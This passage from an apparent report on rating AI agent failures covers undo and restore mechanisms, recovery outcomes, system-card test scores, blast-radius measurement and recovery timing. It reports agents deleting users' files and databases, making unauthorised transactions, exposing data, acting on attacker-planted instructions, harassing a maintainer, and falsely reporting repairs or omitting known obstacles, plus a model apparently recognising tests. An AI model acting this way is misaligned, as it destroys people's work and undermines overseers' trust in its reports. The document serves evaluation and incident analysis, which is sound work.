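Restoring the whole file brought back the original text, byte for byte, in all 12 attempts. A check against only the saved copy would have passed all of them, including the eight that destroyed a colleague's work. Once other people have edited a file, it can't both match the original and contain their changes. A restore should produce the state that would exist if the agent had never made its edit, the baseline Krakovna and colleagues used for the sushi belt.

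The evidence is narrower than the number 48 makes it look. The four trials in each cell used versions of a short text that differed only in their characters and line endings. The later edit always came after the agent's edit and before the recovery, so nobody has tested a restore that runs while a person is typing. The trials show that these failures happen, but not how often.

A working backup can also reduce oversight of the agent. Waghmare and Sufi found 59 cases in their recorded agent runs in which an agent added text to a file. In 15 of them, the file was private enough for a saved copy to make the action R1, so the software no longer asked for approval. All 15 simulated restores were exact, but 14 of the cases came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to find. The added text was not necessarily harmful, but being able to restore a file doesn't show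 that the agent had a good reason to change it.

### Undo commands in Git and databases

Most software developers use Git to keep a history of their files. Each saved point in the history is a commit, and the latest commit on a branch is the branch tip. Waghmare and Sufi's registry rates an agent's commit as R1 because Git has a documented way to undo it, the soft reset, which moves the branch tip back one commit and leaves the files unchanged.

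The soft reset worked in the ordinary case but failed when the developer was halfway through a merge, which combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps small marker files that record what is being combined, and it removes them when a commit finishes the merge. After the reset, the branch tip, staging area and files were as before but the markers were missing, so a developer who looked only at the files would see nothing wrong. If the developer then committed, Git would record an ordinary change with no link to the other line of work.

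The same command can also remove the wrong commit. If a colleague commits after the agent does, going back one commit takes the colleague's commit off the branch and leaves the agent's in place. The colleague's file stays on the disk, so the work isn't lost. A guard that first checks whether the agent's commit is still the latest prevented this error in both trials.

An agent can also disturb the staging area. Developers sometimes stage one version of a file and then keep editing it. If an agent clears the staging area, the obvious repair, adding the file again, stages the newer version instead of the one the developer had chosen.

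Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in SQLite, the database program whose leftover internal table put table creation in R2. The obvious way to undo creating a table is to delete it, but that also erases any rows added since. The database then matches its original state exactly, because the original had neither the table nor the rows.

The tool for changing existing data had a different fault. It committed each change before reporting back to the agent, so a later ROLLBACK command had no open transaction to cancel. An agent, or a person reading its log, could easily mistake the ROLLBACK for a repair. A conditional repair using values recorded in advance did work. For example, if an agent changes a price from £5 to £50, the repair sets it back to £5 only if it is still £50. If someone has already corrected the price to £6, the repair changes nothing. This preserved later edits in every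 trial, whether they were to the same row or a different one.

These tests covered six tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts, and a complete second run gave identical results. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe particular undo claims, so the share that failed isn't an estimate of the failure rate for other tools. They first had to define "the same state". For Git, they included the merge markers but not the internal log of past branch positions. The soft reset would have passed if they had left out the markers. For SQLite, they compared tables and rows but not the file's layout on disk. The fifth step of the drill needs a similar list of what to compare, agreed before anyone looks at the result.

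### A closed browser tab

An agent that operates a web browser can easily close, by mistake, a tab holding text the user has typed but not sent. Waghmare and Sufi tried to recover such drafts in Chromium (the open-source basis of Google Chrome), Firefox and Safari, using five page designs that differed in how they saved the typed text. The table shows what came back when they reopened the closed tab with the browser's own restore function. "Earlier" means that only the first part of the draft came back.

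| How the page saved the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | All | All | Nothing |
| Browser's temporary storage for that tab | All | All | Nothing |
| Permanent storage on the computer, at every change | All | All | All |
| Permanent storage, after the first edit only | All | All | Earlier |
| Formatted-text editor, no saving | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

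Opening the page's address again, instead of restoring the tab, gave the same result in all three browsers. The full draft came back only where the page had permanently saved every change, and the page that had saved the first edit brought back only that edit. For the four text-box designs, restarting Chromium or Firefox had the same effect as reopening the address. A user who restarts the browser may therefore lose a draft that restoring the tab would have recovered.

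The table can't be used to rank browsers, because Waghmare and Sufi ran Chromium and Firefox by remote control without a visible window but operated Safari through its ordinary menus, and the versions and settings differed. An empty text box also doesn't prove that a specialist couldn't recover the draft. The registry rates closing a tab as R3 and the human reviewer preferred R4, but a single class doesn't fit an action whose outcome ranges from full recovery to total loss. A drill for an agent that uses a browser has to cover the actual browser and site and the route the user would take.

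### What users report after a real failure

Laboratory tests can show that a recovery method may fail, but not what happens to people who depend on one. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public reports of such outcomes for 50 agent systems, up to 9 November 2026. Twenty-six of the systems were coding harnesses, which are programs that run a model in a loop and let it use tools on the user's machine. Twelve were open-source platforms for keeping agents running, such as n8n and Letta, and 12 were research prototypes.

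The study graded the evidence for eight recovery mechanisms in each system. The highest grade required a report from an identifiable person who had used the mechanism in a real run. All 128 of these reports came from the harnesses and platforms, and Hapuarachchi recorded whether each run recovered.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 19 | 15% |
| Partial recovery | 54 | 42% |
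| Failure | 45 | 35% |
| Unclear | 10 | 8% |

The mechanisms meant to restore an earlier state did worst. Checkpoints, which save an agent's progress so that a run can resume after a crash, fully recovered the run in one of 27 reports, partially recovered it in 13 and failed in 13. Some users had to delete stale lock files by hand before a session would resume, and others had sessions resume without their settings. Rollback fully recovered the run in one of 15 reports. A user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work, as happened in the whole-file trials. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had started.

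Logs did much better. They contributed to full recovery in seven of 25 reports and failed outright in none, because users could work out what had happened from the stored transcript and repair it. This comparison is not quite fair to the other mechanisms, since a log restores nothing by itself and a person still has to make the repair. Requests for human approval recovered the run in seven of 22 reports and failed in nine. In one failure, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation. The agent then ran a command in the user's home folders that deletes files and folders without asking.

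These figures are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people file publicly to tell developers that something is broken. Suppose an undo command works for 990 of 1,000 users, five of the other ten file an issue, and one satisfied user writes a blog post. The public record then contains five failures in six reports, although the command failed only 1% of the time.

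Two of the study's rules skew its results in the same direction. Hapuarachchi did not count statements of habit, so a developer who wrote "I use undo every day and it works" would not appear among the 128. The study also kept one result for each mechanism in each system, so a popular tool with thousands of successful rollbacks a day has the same weight as one that a few dozen people use.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. AI agents coded the cases in two separate passes, one with an Anthropic model and one with an OpenAI model, and the two passes gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. In 35 cases, both passes recorded that someone had used a mechanism in a real run but gave different outcomes, and a further AI step settled those from the archived sources. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label, but no second person did so independently.

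The reports are still useful for planning a drill because each describes a way recovery can go wrong. The Kilo Code case is a reason to add sub-agents to the first step, and the Aider case is a reason to leave some work uncommitted before testing undo.

### Why products do not compensate for outside effects

Almost none of the products offer compensation, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a charge. Three of the 12 research prototypes had measured results for it, and six at least described it. Among the 38 harnesses and platforms, only Langflow and Letta had anything similar, and both just clean up their own records when a later step fails. None of the 38 offers a way to reverse what the agent did in someone else's system. None of the 128 reports concerns compensation, because users had no such feature to report on.

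Hapuarachchi found that the products deal with outside effects by trying to prevent them, through approval requests and sandboxes, and by restoring files on the user's machine. The prototypes come with stronger promises. The study counted 56 guarantees about recovery, 12 of them with a formal definition or proof, but found no public report of anyone relying on one in real operation. (Hapuarachchi co-wrote one of the prototypes.)

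The gap probably exists because a harness can restore any file in the same way, but needs specific information to compensate for each outside effect. It can save a file before the agent edits it without knowing what the file is for. To cancel a hotel booking, it needs to know the hotel's cancellation command, deadline and fee, and it needs different information to cancel a flight. Tools rarely supply any of this. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the standard MCP annotations have no field for an opposite action, its cost or its deadline, and R2 is the rarest class in their registry.

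The demand may also be weaker among the systems in the study because most are coding tools, whose users worry mainly about files. A travel company that builds its own booking agent may well have written a cancellation step for it, and the study would not have detected that.

So a rater who labels an off-the-shelf agent's action R2 is usually relying on a person to compensate for it. An easy way to test this is to have the agent place a small real order, ask whoever is responsible to cancel it, and record how much money comes back and when. If nobody knows who is responsible, R3 is a better fit.

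### Can an agent repair its own damage?

Many users respond to an agent's mistake by telling the agent to undo it. OpenAI has tested how well its models do this and reports the results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each new model.

OpenAI noticed that models in Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. Even an instruction like "clean the folder" can lead an agent to permanently delete those edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company changed its training to address this. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model received a reward if it left them alone. OpenAI also wrote a new test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

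OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) added a test in which the model works for a long time in a folder that also contains a simulated user's changes, then has to revert its own changes without touching the user's. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
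| Reverted its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Avoiding damage and repairing it are different skills. GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse at both parts of the repair test. OpenAI does not explain why. Training might have made the model reluctant to revert anything, which would explain its score of 0.01 for reverting its own changes, but that reluctance should also have preserved more of the user's work, and less survived. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work about half the time but reverted its own changes perfectly in fewer than a fifth of cases. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.5 specifically to do both, and it scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5.4 on perfect reversion.

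Even so, GPT-5.5 failed to revert its changes perfectly in 48% of attempts and failed to keep the user's work intact in 43%. OpenAI picked long and difficult cases, so everyday results are probably better. The scores are still a good reason to copy the damaged folder before asking an agent to fix it. OpenAI notes that destructive actions can be especially common in tasks such as reverting files and cleaning up. A failed repair can destroy something the original mistake left intact, and without a copy of the damaged state, nobody can go back and try another method.

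### Later tests of destructive actions

The test changed with the next generation of models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the model has to complete a task in an environment where testers have deliberately placed user changes and data that it might overwrite. OpenAI had previously run its models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without such instructions. The test counts the runs in which the model overwrote nothing it shouldn't have, and separately counts those in which it also completed the task correctly.

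| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined score is more informative than the avoidance score, since a model could avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, overwrote nothing in 83 of every 100 runs, but it got the task wrong in 39 of those 83. OpenAI did not repeat the reversion test alongside these scores, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 is better than GPT-5.5 at undoing its own changes.

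By September, OpenAI had moved to simulated workplaces. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model works with email, messaging, project management and sales software. The testers made the instructions ambiguous, gave different items similar names and set up complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. They ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which instructs the model when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often each bad outcome occurred, so lower is better.

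| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions, but OpenAI later added a note that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. The test also measures something different from the coding tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overwrote data in 17% of the coding runs but took a destructive action in only 2.9% of the office runs, so a score for "destructive actions" means little without a description of the task.

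A backup can't repair most of the bad outcomes that remain. With the policy on, which is the default for users, GPT-6 Astra still made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of runs and exposed data in 4.5%. The transaction may be refundable, but the exposed data is R4. When OpenAI launched the model, it reported results from an internal benchmark of hard business scenarios, which included deleting data and exposing confidential information. GPT-6 Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures combine deletions with disclosures, so they can't be used to judge how much of the remaining harm is recoverable.

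### When the agent says that it has put things back

An agent that has failed to revert a change may still report that it succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's card includes a test of coding deception that counts misleading statements in the agent's final message, including false reports of completed actions and of checks it never ran. A false claim to have restored a file would count. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks that tend to elicit dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so the rates in normal use should be lower. The comparison doesn't separate false claims about reverting from the other kinds.

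The newest models are not better on every measure of honest reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "blocker deception", reports in its overview that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In a repair, such an obstacle might be a backup that the agent couldn't open, and leaving it out would make the repair sound more complete than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, is more pessimistic about the similar scores because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which Mowshowitz expects to make tests more misleading.

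The fifth step of the drill deals with both false reports and omissions, as long as the comparison doesn't go through the agent. A person, or a separate program with its own access, should compare the restored files with the saved copy and check that other people's later changes are still there. Until then, a rating should treat "the agent restored the table" as unconfirmed and list the residual loss as unknown.

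## Counting the systems and people affected

Even when a failure is fully repaired, its severity also depends on how far the damage spread before the repair was complete. The potential blast radius, meaning the systems and people the failure could have affected, needs to be counted separately from those it did affect.

The harm an incident causes can be much less than the harm it could have caused. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, the codes that programs use to log in. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) rated the harm that occurred at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale and the harm that attackers could have caused at 4 to 5.

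The rating of a past failure should include the number of systems and people it affected. The number an agent could affect helps determine what it should be allowed to do, and a long run without trouble doesn't reduce that number. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends that evaluators examine both what an agent did and the unauthorised effects that its permissions still allow.

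### Tracing what an agent could reach

The trace starts from the agent's credentials rather than its job description, which at the bicycle shop would not have mentioned the backups.

1. List the agent's tools and credentials. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a record that developers fill in before an agent goes live, covering its tools, the scope of its credentials, its memory and the outside systems it can affect. Such a record holds only what the developers declared, so check it against the permissions on the actual accounts.
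2. List everything each credential can change. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes a method that draws permissions as a network and counts every resource the agent can get to. If one of those resources is a file containing another password, add whatever that password opens, and repeat until the list stops growing.
3. Add the sub-agents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of its task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) contains a proof that a sub-agent can never reach further than the agent that appointed it, provided that each handover can only narrow the permissions and the remaining damage budget. If the sub-agents have logins of their own, the proof doesn't apply and each one needs its own trace.
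4. Add whatever depends on the things already listed, such as the warehouse's packing lists.
5. Note any limits that the agent can't change itself, such as a £200 daily cap on refunds.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because agents also depend on each other's output. *Airlock* (2026) describes tests on a smart-home service in which a team of agents answered users and switched desk lamps, while an independent agent ran two other devices. Agents in different branches read shared memory, so a mistake by one could lead another to send a bad command, even if the first had no permission to control the device.

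Stopping the faulty agent's team protected the lamps, but it also shut down the assistant. Blocking every command to every device completely stopped the independent agent, although it had never read the team's schedule. An emergency stop therefore has its own blast radius, and the trace should include what would stop working if someone used it.

The simplest way to express the result is as a share. *MemSentry* (2026), a method for detecting harmful entries in an agent's memory, divides the number of components that an entry could affect, directly or through dependencies, by the total number of components in the system. Suppose the tea shop's software has 12 components. Its agent can change the order table and the delivery rates. The website, packing lists, customer service screen and monthly accounts all depend on those two, so the share is 6/12, or 0.5. This measure is quick to calculate,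 but it counts the monthly accounts and the website equally.

### Counting what a failure did reach

A count of what a failure actually affected needs a unit, and different units give very different numbers. The tea shop's 10,000 orders, for example, came from 6,200 customers. When the agent deleted the table, the shop closed its website for the six hours the repair took.

| Unit | Count | What it includes |
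|---|---|---|
| Systems | 4 | The order table, and the website, packing lists and customer service screen that depend on it |
| Records | 10,000 | Every deleted order, including the 300 that never came back |
| Customers | 360 | Everyone who lost an order or an edit, or whose parcel came late |
| People | 384 | The 360 customers, 20 people waiting for gifts and four staff who worked on the repair |

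Lost orders affected 280 customers, lost edits 25, and late parcels 85. These add up to 390, but 30 customers were affected in two of these ways and none in all three, so the total is 360 different customers. Adding up records instead would count a customer with four lost orders four times.

The rater also has to say what "affected" means. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out when banks and other financial firms must treat a computer failure as a major incident. It counts clients as affected if they could not use the service or if the incident harmed them in some other way. Its thresholds include more than 10% of the clients who use the service and more than 100,000 clients. If the rule applied to shops, the tea shop's 360 customers would be 5.8% of its total, below the 10% threshold. But none of the 6,200 customers could look up an order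 during the repair, so counting all of them, whether or not they tried, gives 100%.

Some affected people leave no record, such as those who found the website closed and gave up. When the number is unknown, the European Commission's rule requires an estimate based on a comparable period. If the tea shop normally takes 60 orders between 09:00 and 15:00 on that weekday, about 60 customers may have found the website closed. Some of them probably came back later, so a fair entry is "360 known, up to 60 more estimated". These customers belong in the count even though the owner closed the website, because the deletion made the closure necessary.

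Downstream effects can outnumber direct ones when the damaged system belongs to a supplier. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a rental management platform whose lost database also disrupted its customers. The count is one if it includes only companies whose data the agent deleted. The platform's customers have their own customers too, so a rater should state how many layers the count includes.

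The count also needs a cut-off date, because effects keep turning up. At 15:00 on the day of the deletion, the tea shop could have identified the 280 customers with lost orders from its payment company's list, but it would have learned about most of the late parcels only when people complained. A sensible cut-off comes after every process that depends on the data has run at least once. If the accounts run at the end of the month, a count that closes before then will miss any errors in them.

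### GuardedAct's estimate of the damage before an action

Some systems calculate a potential blast radius automatically, just before an agent acts. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built one called GuardedAct for online services made up of many small programs. When something breaks, a language model proposes repairs, such as restarting a service or diverting its traffic, and GuardedAct simulates each one before allowing it. The estimate for an action *a* aimed at service *t* is

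$$B(a) = \sum_{s \in N_d(t)} w(s) \cdot p(s \mid a)$$

N<sub>d</sub>(t) is the set of services reachable from *t* in at most *d* steps along the dependency map. The weight w(s) is the traffic of service *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that action *a* will degrade that service.

Suppose an agent wants to restart the tea shop's order database, and three services depend on it.

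| Service | Traffic weight | Probability of degradation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website checkout | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Packing lists | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Monthly accounts | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The blast radius is 0.45 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.85.

The probabilities come from a simulation. GuardedAct builds a simple stand-in for each service, connects the stand-ins according to the dependency map and replays the last five minutes of real measurements. It then applies the action and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses (the 99th percentile) take over 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The probability is the share of the 60 seconds that the service spends degraded, so the checkout's 0.5 means it was degraded for 30 seconds.

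p therefore measures duration as well as likelihood. The checkout would get 0.5 if it were certain to be down for half a minute. A service that stays down for the whole simulation gets 1, whether the real outage would last one minute or six hours. A rater still has to estimate the recovery time separately.

The weights have a similar weakness because they measure how busy a service is, not how much people need it. If the restart also knocked out the monthly accounts for the full 60 seconds, the score would rise only to 0.95, even on the day a tax return was due.

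Cai and colleagues label an action as low, medium or high risk by comparing its score with those of 50 past incidents, split at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. A score of 0.85 could therefore be high risk in a system whose past incidents were mostly minor, and low risk in one with frequent large failures. Cai and colleagues set *d* to three because, in a pilot study, effects beyond three steps made up less than 2% of the total degradation.

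GuardedAct was tested on a sample social network running on 30 small program instances. Five faults, such as a memory leak and a wrong traffic limit, were each introduced 100 times, for 500 trials. The damage column shows the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

| Method | Damage to unaffected services | Trials that recovered | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
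| Model acts directly | 25.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Fixed list of repairs for each fault | 19.8% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Model limited to five types of action, no simulation | 14.2% | 78.0% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 5.2% | 87.4% | 35.0% |

Limiting the model to five types of action accounts for 11.4 points of the 20.4-point fall from 25.6% to 5.2%. The other nine come from the rest of GuardedAct, which includes a gate that weighs the blast-radius estimate against how easily someone could reverse the action and sends doubtful cases to a person. Cai and colleagues also removed GuardedAct's parts one at a time, but they report the effect on recovery rather than on damage, so the estimate's contribution to the fall is unknown.

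The trials cover one application and five kinds of fault, and Cai and colleagues caution that other systems may have a different spread of blast radii. GuardedAct also assumes that the dependency map is complete. If a fourth service with a weight of 0.6 relied on the tea shop's database but was missing from the map, the estimate would stay at 0.85 when the true figure might be 1.45. Systems that have grown for years are likely to have such gaps, and they are also where an estimate would be most useful.

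### Counting changed outcomes

Sometimes the mistake is a change to the agent itself, such as a badly worded new instruction. The order table is then intact, but the mistake affects the conversations the agent handled while the change was live. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) defines the blast radius of such a change as the share of test tasks whose outcome differs from the unchanged agent's.

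One experiment used 50 simulated airline customer service tasks, each scored as a pass or a fail, with four runs per task. Language models vary from run to run, so the unchanged agent was first compared with itself. Its outcomes differed on 8% of tasks, a noise floor of 0.08. Four edits to the agent's instructions were then deployed one at a time, but the test runs for one were lost. The other three had blast radii of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.24, on average 0.17 above the noise floor (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27).

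Of the 38 changed outcomes, 20 went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate across 150 results fell by little more than one percentage point. A company that watched only the pass rate would notice almost no change, although about one task in six had changed by more than chance would explain. Because only the changes from pass to fail are harmful, a severity rating should list the two directions separately.

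A rater can use these figures when nobody has checked the real conversations. Suppose an edited agent served 2,000 customers before someone withdrew the edit. If their requests resembled the test tasks, about 340 outcomes changed beyond what chance would explain, with a plausible range of 160 to 540, and perhaps 180 of the 340 got worse. Wang and Qi describe their measure as a lower bound because it covers only the test tasks. Real side effects, such as a refund the agent issued, need separate tracking.

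The study also tested two ways to withdraw an edit. When Wang and Qi restored a saved copy of the old instructions, 95% of outcomes matched those from before the edit, the same share as when they reran the unchanged agent. They then hid the old instructions and had a model write a replacement. Its three attempts matched the earlier outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks. The platform's check rejected all three, so none would have gone live. The attempts were also close rewrites of each other, so they are weak evidence about other ways of writing a replacement.

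The cut-off date for counting affected customers depends on how the agent's old instructions are restored. The count can stop once they are restored from a saved copy. If they are regenerated instead, customers served afterwards may still get different results, so the count has to continue. Neither method changes what the agent has already told people.

### Harm per person, and people outside the contract

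A failure that affects 360 customers could mean 360 late parcels or 360 leaked medical records. Shang and colleagues therefore rate scale separately from target susceptibility, which is how sensitive or defenceless each affected entity is. The same action is worse if it affects health records than if it affects operating logs. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that severity scales in incident rules should adjust for who was affected. For example, a chatbot that reinforces delusions does far more harm to a user with psychosis than to one without it.

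*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) draws on the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which already records the number of people affected separately from severity. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, which run from 0 to 5 and distinguish direct, indirect and inferred harm. A rater with less time can add a line for the worst-affected person. At the tea shop, the typical affected customer might have lost a £15 order or waited an extra day, while one hotel lost a £3,000 order for a conference that morning.

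The European Commission's rule makes some allowance for this, because a single "relevant" client can be enough to meet the client threshold. But relevance depends on how harm to that client affects the firm's business goals and the market. A client with a large account would therefore qualify more easily than a pensioner who could not pay the rent.

The rule also leaves out most people who have no contract with the firm, because it includes third parties only if the client's contract explicitly names them as beneficiaries. The tea shop's 20 gift recipients would not count. An agent can also harm people who have no connection to its operator. In one of Gomez and colleagues' cases, a coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change and then targeted that person publicly. Nobody has identified the operator. No customers were affected in that case, so the count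 has to be of people, not just customers.

Counts of incidents, like counts of people, can miss differences in severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the plain number of self-driving incidents with a total weighted by severity. The plain number had levelled off while the weighted total seemed to be rising. The evidence is weak, because the rise was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.078) and only three incidents counted as substantial.

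### One fault that hits many users

A model maker's mistake can affect thousands of unconnected customers. Each sees a small failure on one computer, and a rater who sees only that computer will record a blast radius of one.

Public databases count such cases differently. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files or data. The AI Incident Database lists an investor's lost home folder as *Incident 1671* and a software engineer's lost database as *Incident 1672*. The OECD treats the reports as one incident, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Their definitions partly explain the difference. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event, while the OECD's definition also allows a "series of events".

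There are good reasons to count such cases as one. Reporting thresholds often apply to each incident separately, so a fault that does a little harm in many places never reaches them. Gomez and colleagues cite California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, which sets a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. Sixty failures that each injure one person would stay below it. In their own tests, a case in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced fake sexual images, about 6,700 an hour at the peak, reached a high severity level only after they assessed the images together.

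Under the European Commission's rule, smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Suppose a bank's payment agent fails three times in four months for the same reason, and each failure affects 2,000 of its 50,000 clients, or 4%, which is below the 10% threshold. If each failure hit different clients, the total is 6,000, or 12%. If 1,500 of the clients were the same each time and the other 500 were different, the total is only 3,000, or 6%. To count as major, the failures must also affect critical services and, in most cases, cross another threshold.

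A shared fault can also make many systems fail at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each use an agent that has a 1% chance of deleting the order table in any month. If the mistakes are independent, about ten shops lose their tables in a typical month, and rarely more than 20. If the cause is instead a fault in a model they all use, which a bad update triggers in one month out of 100, all 1,000 shops lose their tables in that month and none do in the other 99. The average is ten shops a month in both cases, but recovery is likely to take longer for everyone when all 1,000 shops are calling the same database engineers and support line.

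Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a version of this for groups of agents built on the same AI model. Adding agents spreads the risk of independent mistakes, but the fault they share still causes a minimum level of loss, however large the group grows. The result holds within their mathematical model, and they call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative, so it doesn't show how large that minimum is for real agents.

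The first argument against merging these failures into one incident is that users of the same model may be affected by different faults. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said the file deletions most commonly happened when the model tried to redefine the home folder as a temporary one and then deleted the real folder by mistake. The engineer in *Incident 1672* lost a database because the agent ran a clean-up command against live data after a test. Both cases fit a broader cause, such as "the model deleted something it shouldn't have", but that description would also cover future deletions, so the incident would have no end.

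Gomez and colleagues found a related problem with continuous, widespread harms. A rule that treats them as one incident triggers permanently and stops being useful. They suggest setting a baseline for such harms and escalating when the rate changes abnormally, but acknowledge that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to set reliable baselines.

Merging cases into a single entry also hides differences in recovery. If a fault deletes the files of 40 users and 30 of them have backups, the entry would probably be labelled irreversible, which is wrong for those 30. Forty separate entries would record each user's outcome correctly but wouldn't show that one repair to the model could protect everyone else.

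A rater can avoid most of this by keeping a separate rating for each user and linking the ratings to one entry for the shared fault. That entry should give the number of different people affected and how many of them recovered. The AI Incident Database does something similar when it groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first one reported. The individual ratings then describe what happened to each user, and the linked entry is the basis for judging the model.

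A useful test for linking cases is whether one specific fix would have prevented them all. A change to how GPT-5.6 handles the home folder would not have prevented the loss of the engineer's database, but a sandbox with no access to personal files or live systems would have prevented both losses. The two cases should therefore be linked in a review of how users run the agent but listed separately among the model's bugs, and the entry should state which fix was used to decide this.

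## Measuring how long recovery takes

Two people timing the same repair can get answers that differ by days if they start or stop the clock at different events. A rater can avoid this by noting when each event happened and calculating the durations afterwards. The table shows these times and durations for the tea shop, assuming the deletion happened on a Monday.

| Event | What to record | Tea shop | Time since the action |
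|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The mistaken tool call finishes | Monday 09:00 | 0 |
| First harm | The effect first gets in someone's way | 09:01, when staff see empty order screens | 1 minute |
| Detection | Someone who can act recognises the failure | 09:04 | 4 minutes |
| Containment | The agent can do no more damage | 09:10, when the owner revokes its login | 10 minutes |
| Service restored | People can do their usual work again | 15:00 | 6 hours |
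| Data restored | The lost records are back | 15:00 for orders up to midnight, never for the overnight ones | 6 hours, or never |
| People made whole | The last affected person has what they are owed | Friday 12:00, when the last refund arrives | 99 hours |

The shop could truthfully report a recovery time of six hours, 99 hours or never, so the entry has to name its end point, as in "six hours to reopen with the midnight data". Even the 99-hour figure leaves out some of the harm, because the hotel that had ordered £3,000 of tea for a Monday morning conference got its money back but had to hold the conference without the tea.

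The damage took less than a second. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports a real case in which an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work. People usually can't react that fast. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 60 incidents in which the repair itself failed. In 54 of them, people had a late chance to intervene or none. In one, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. These cases all went badly, so the proportion is probably lower among agents' mistakes in general.

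Containment at 09:10 saved none of the tea shop's orders, because the agent had already deleted the table. Containment would have helped if the agent had instead been e-mailing customers wrong delivery dates one at a time.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Companies often report recovery times as MTTR, a mean time whose last letter can stand for repair, recovery or resolution. The software company GitLab starts its clock when customers first feel the effect and stops it when staff have mitigated the problem, according to GitLab's *Incident Metrics*. If nobody recorded the start, it uses the time at which someone declared the incident, which can make the recovery look shorter. *DrP* (2025), on Meta's system for investigating failures, counts from detection to resolution. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) also starts recovery at detection, and gives the delay before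 it a separate measure:

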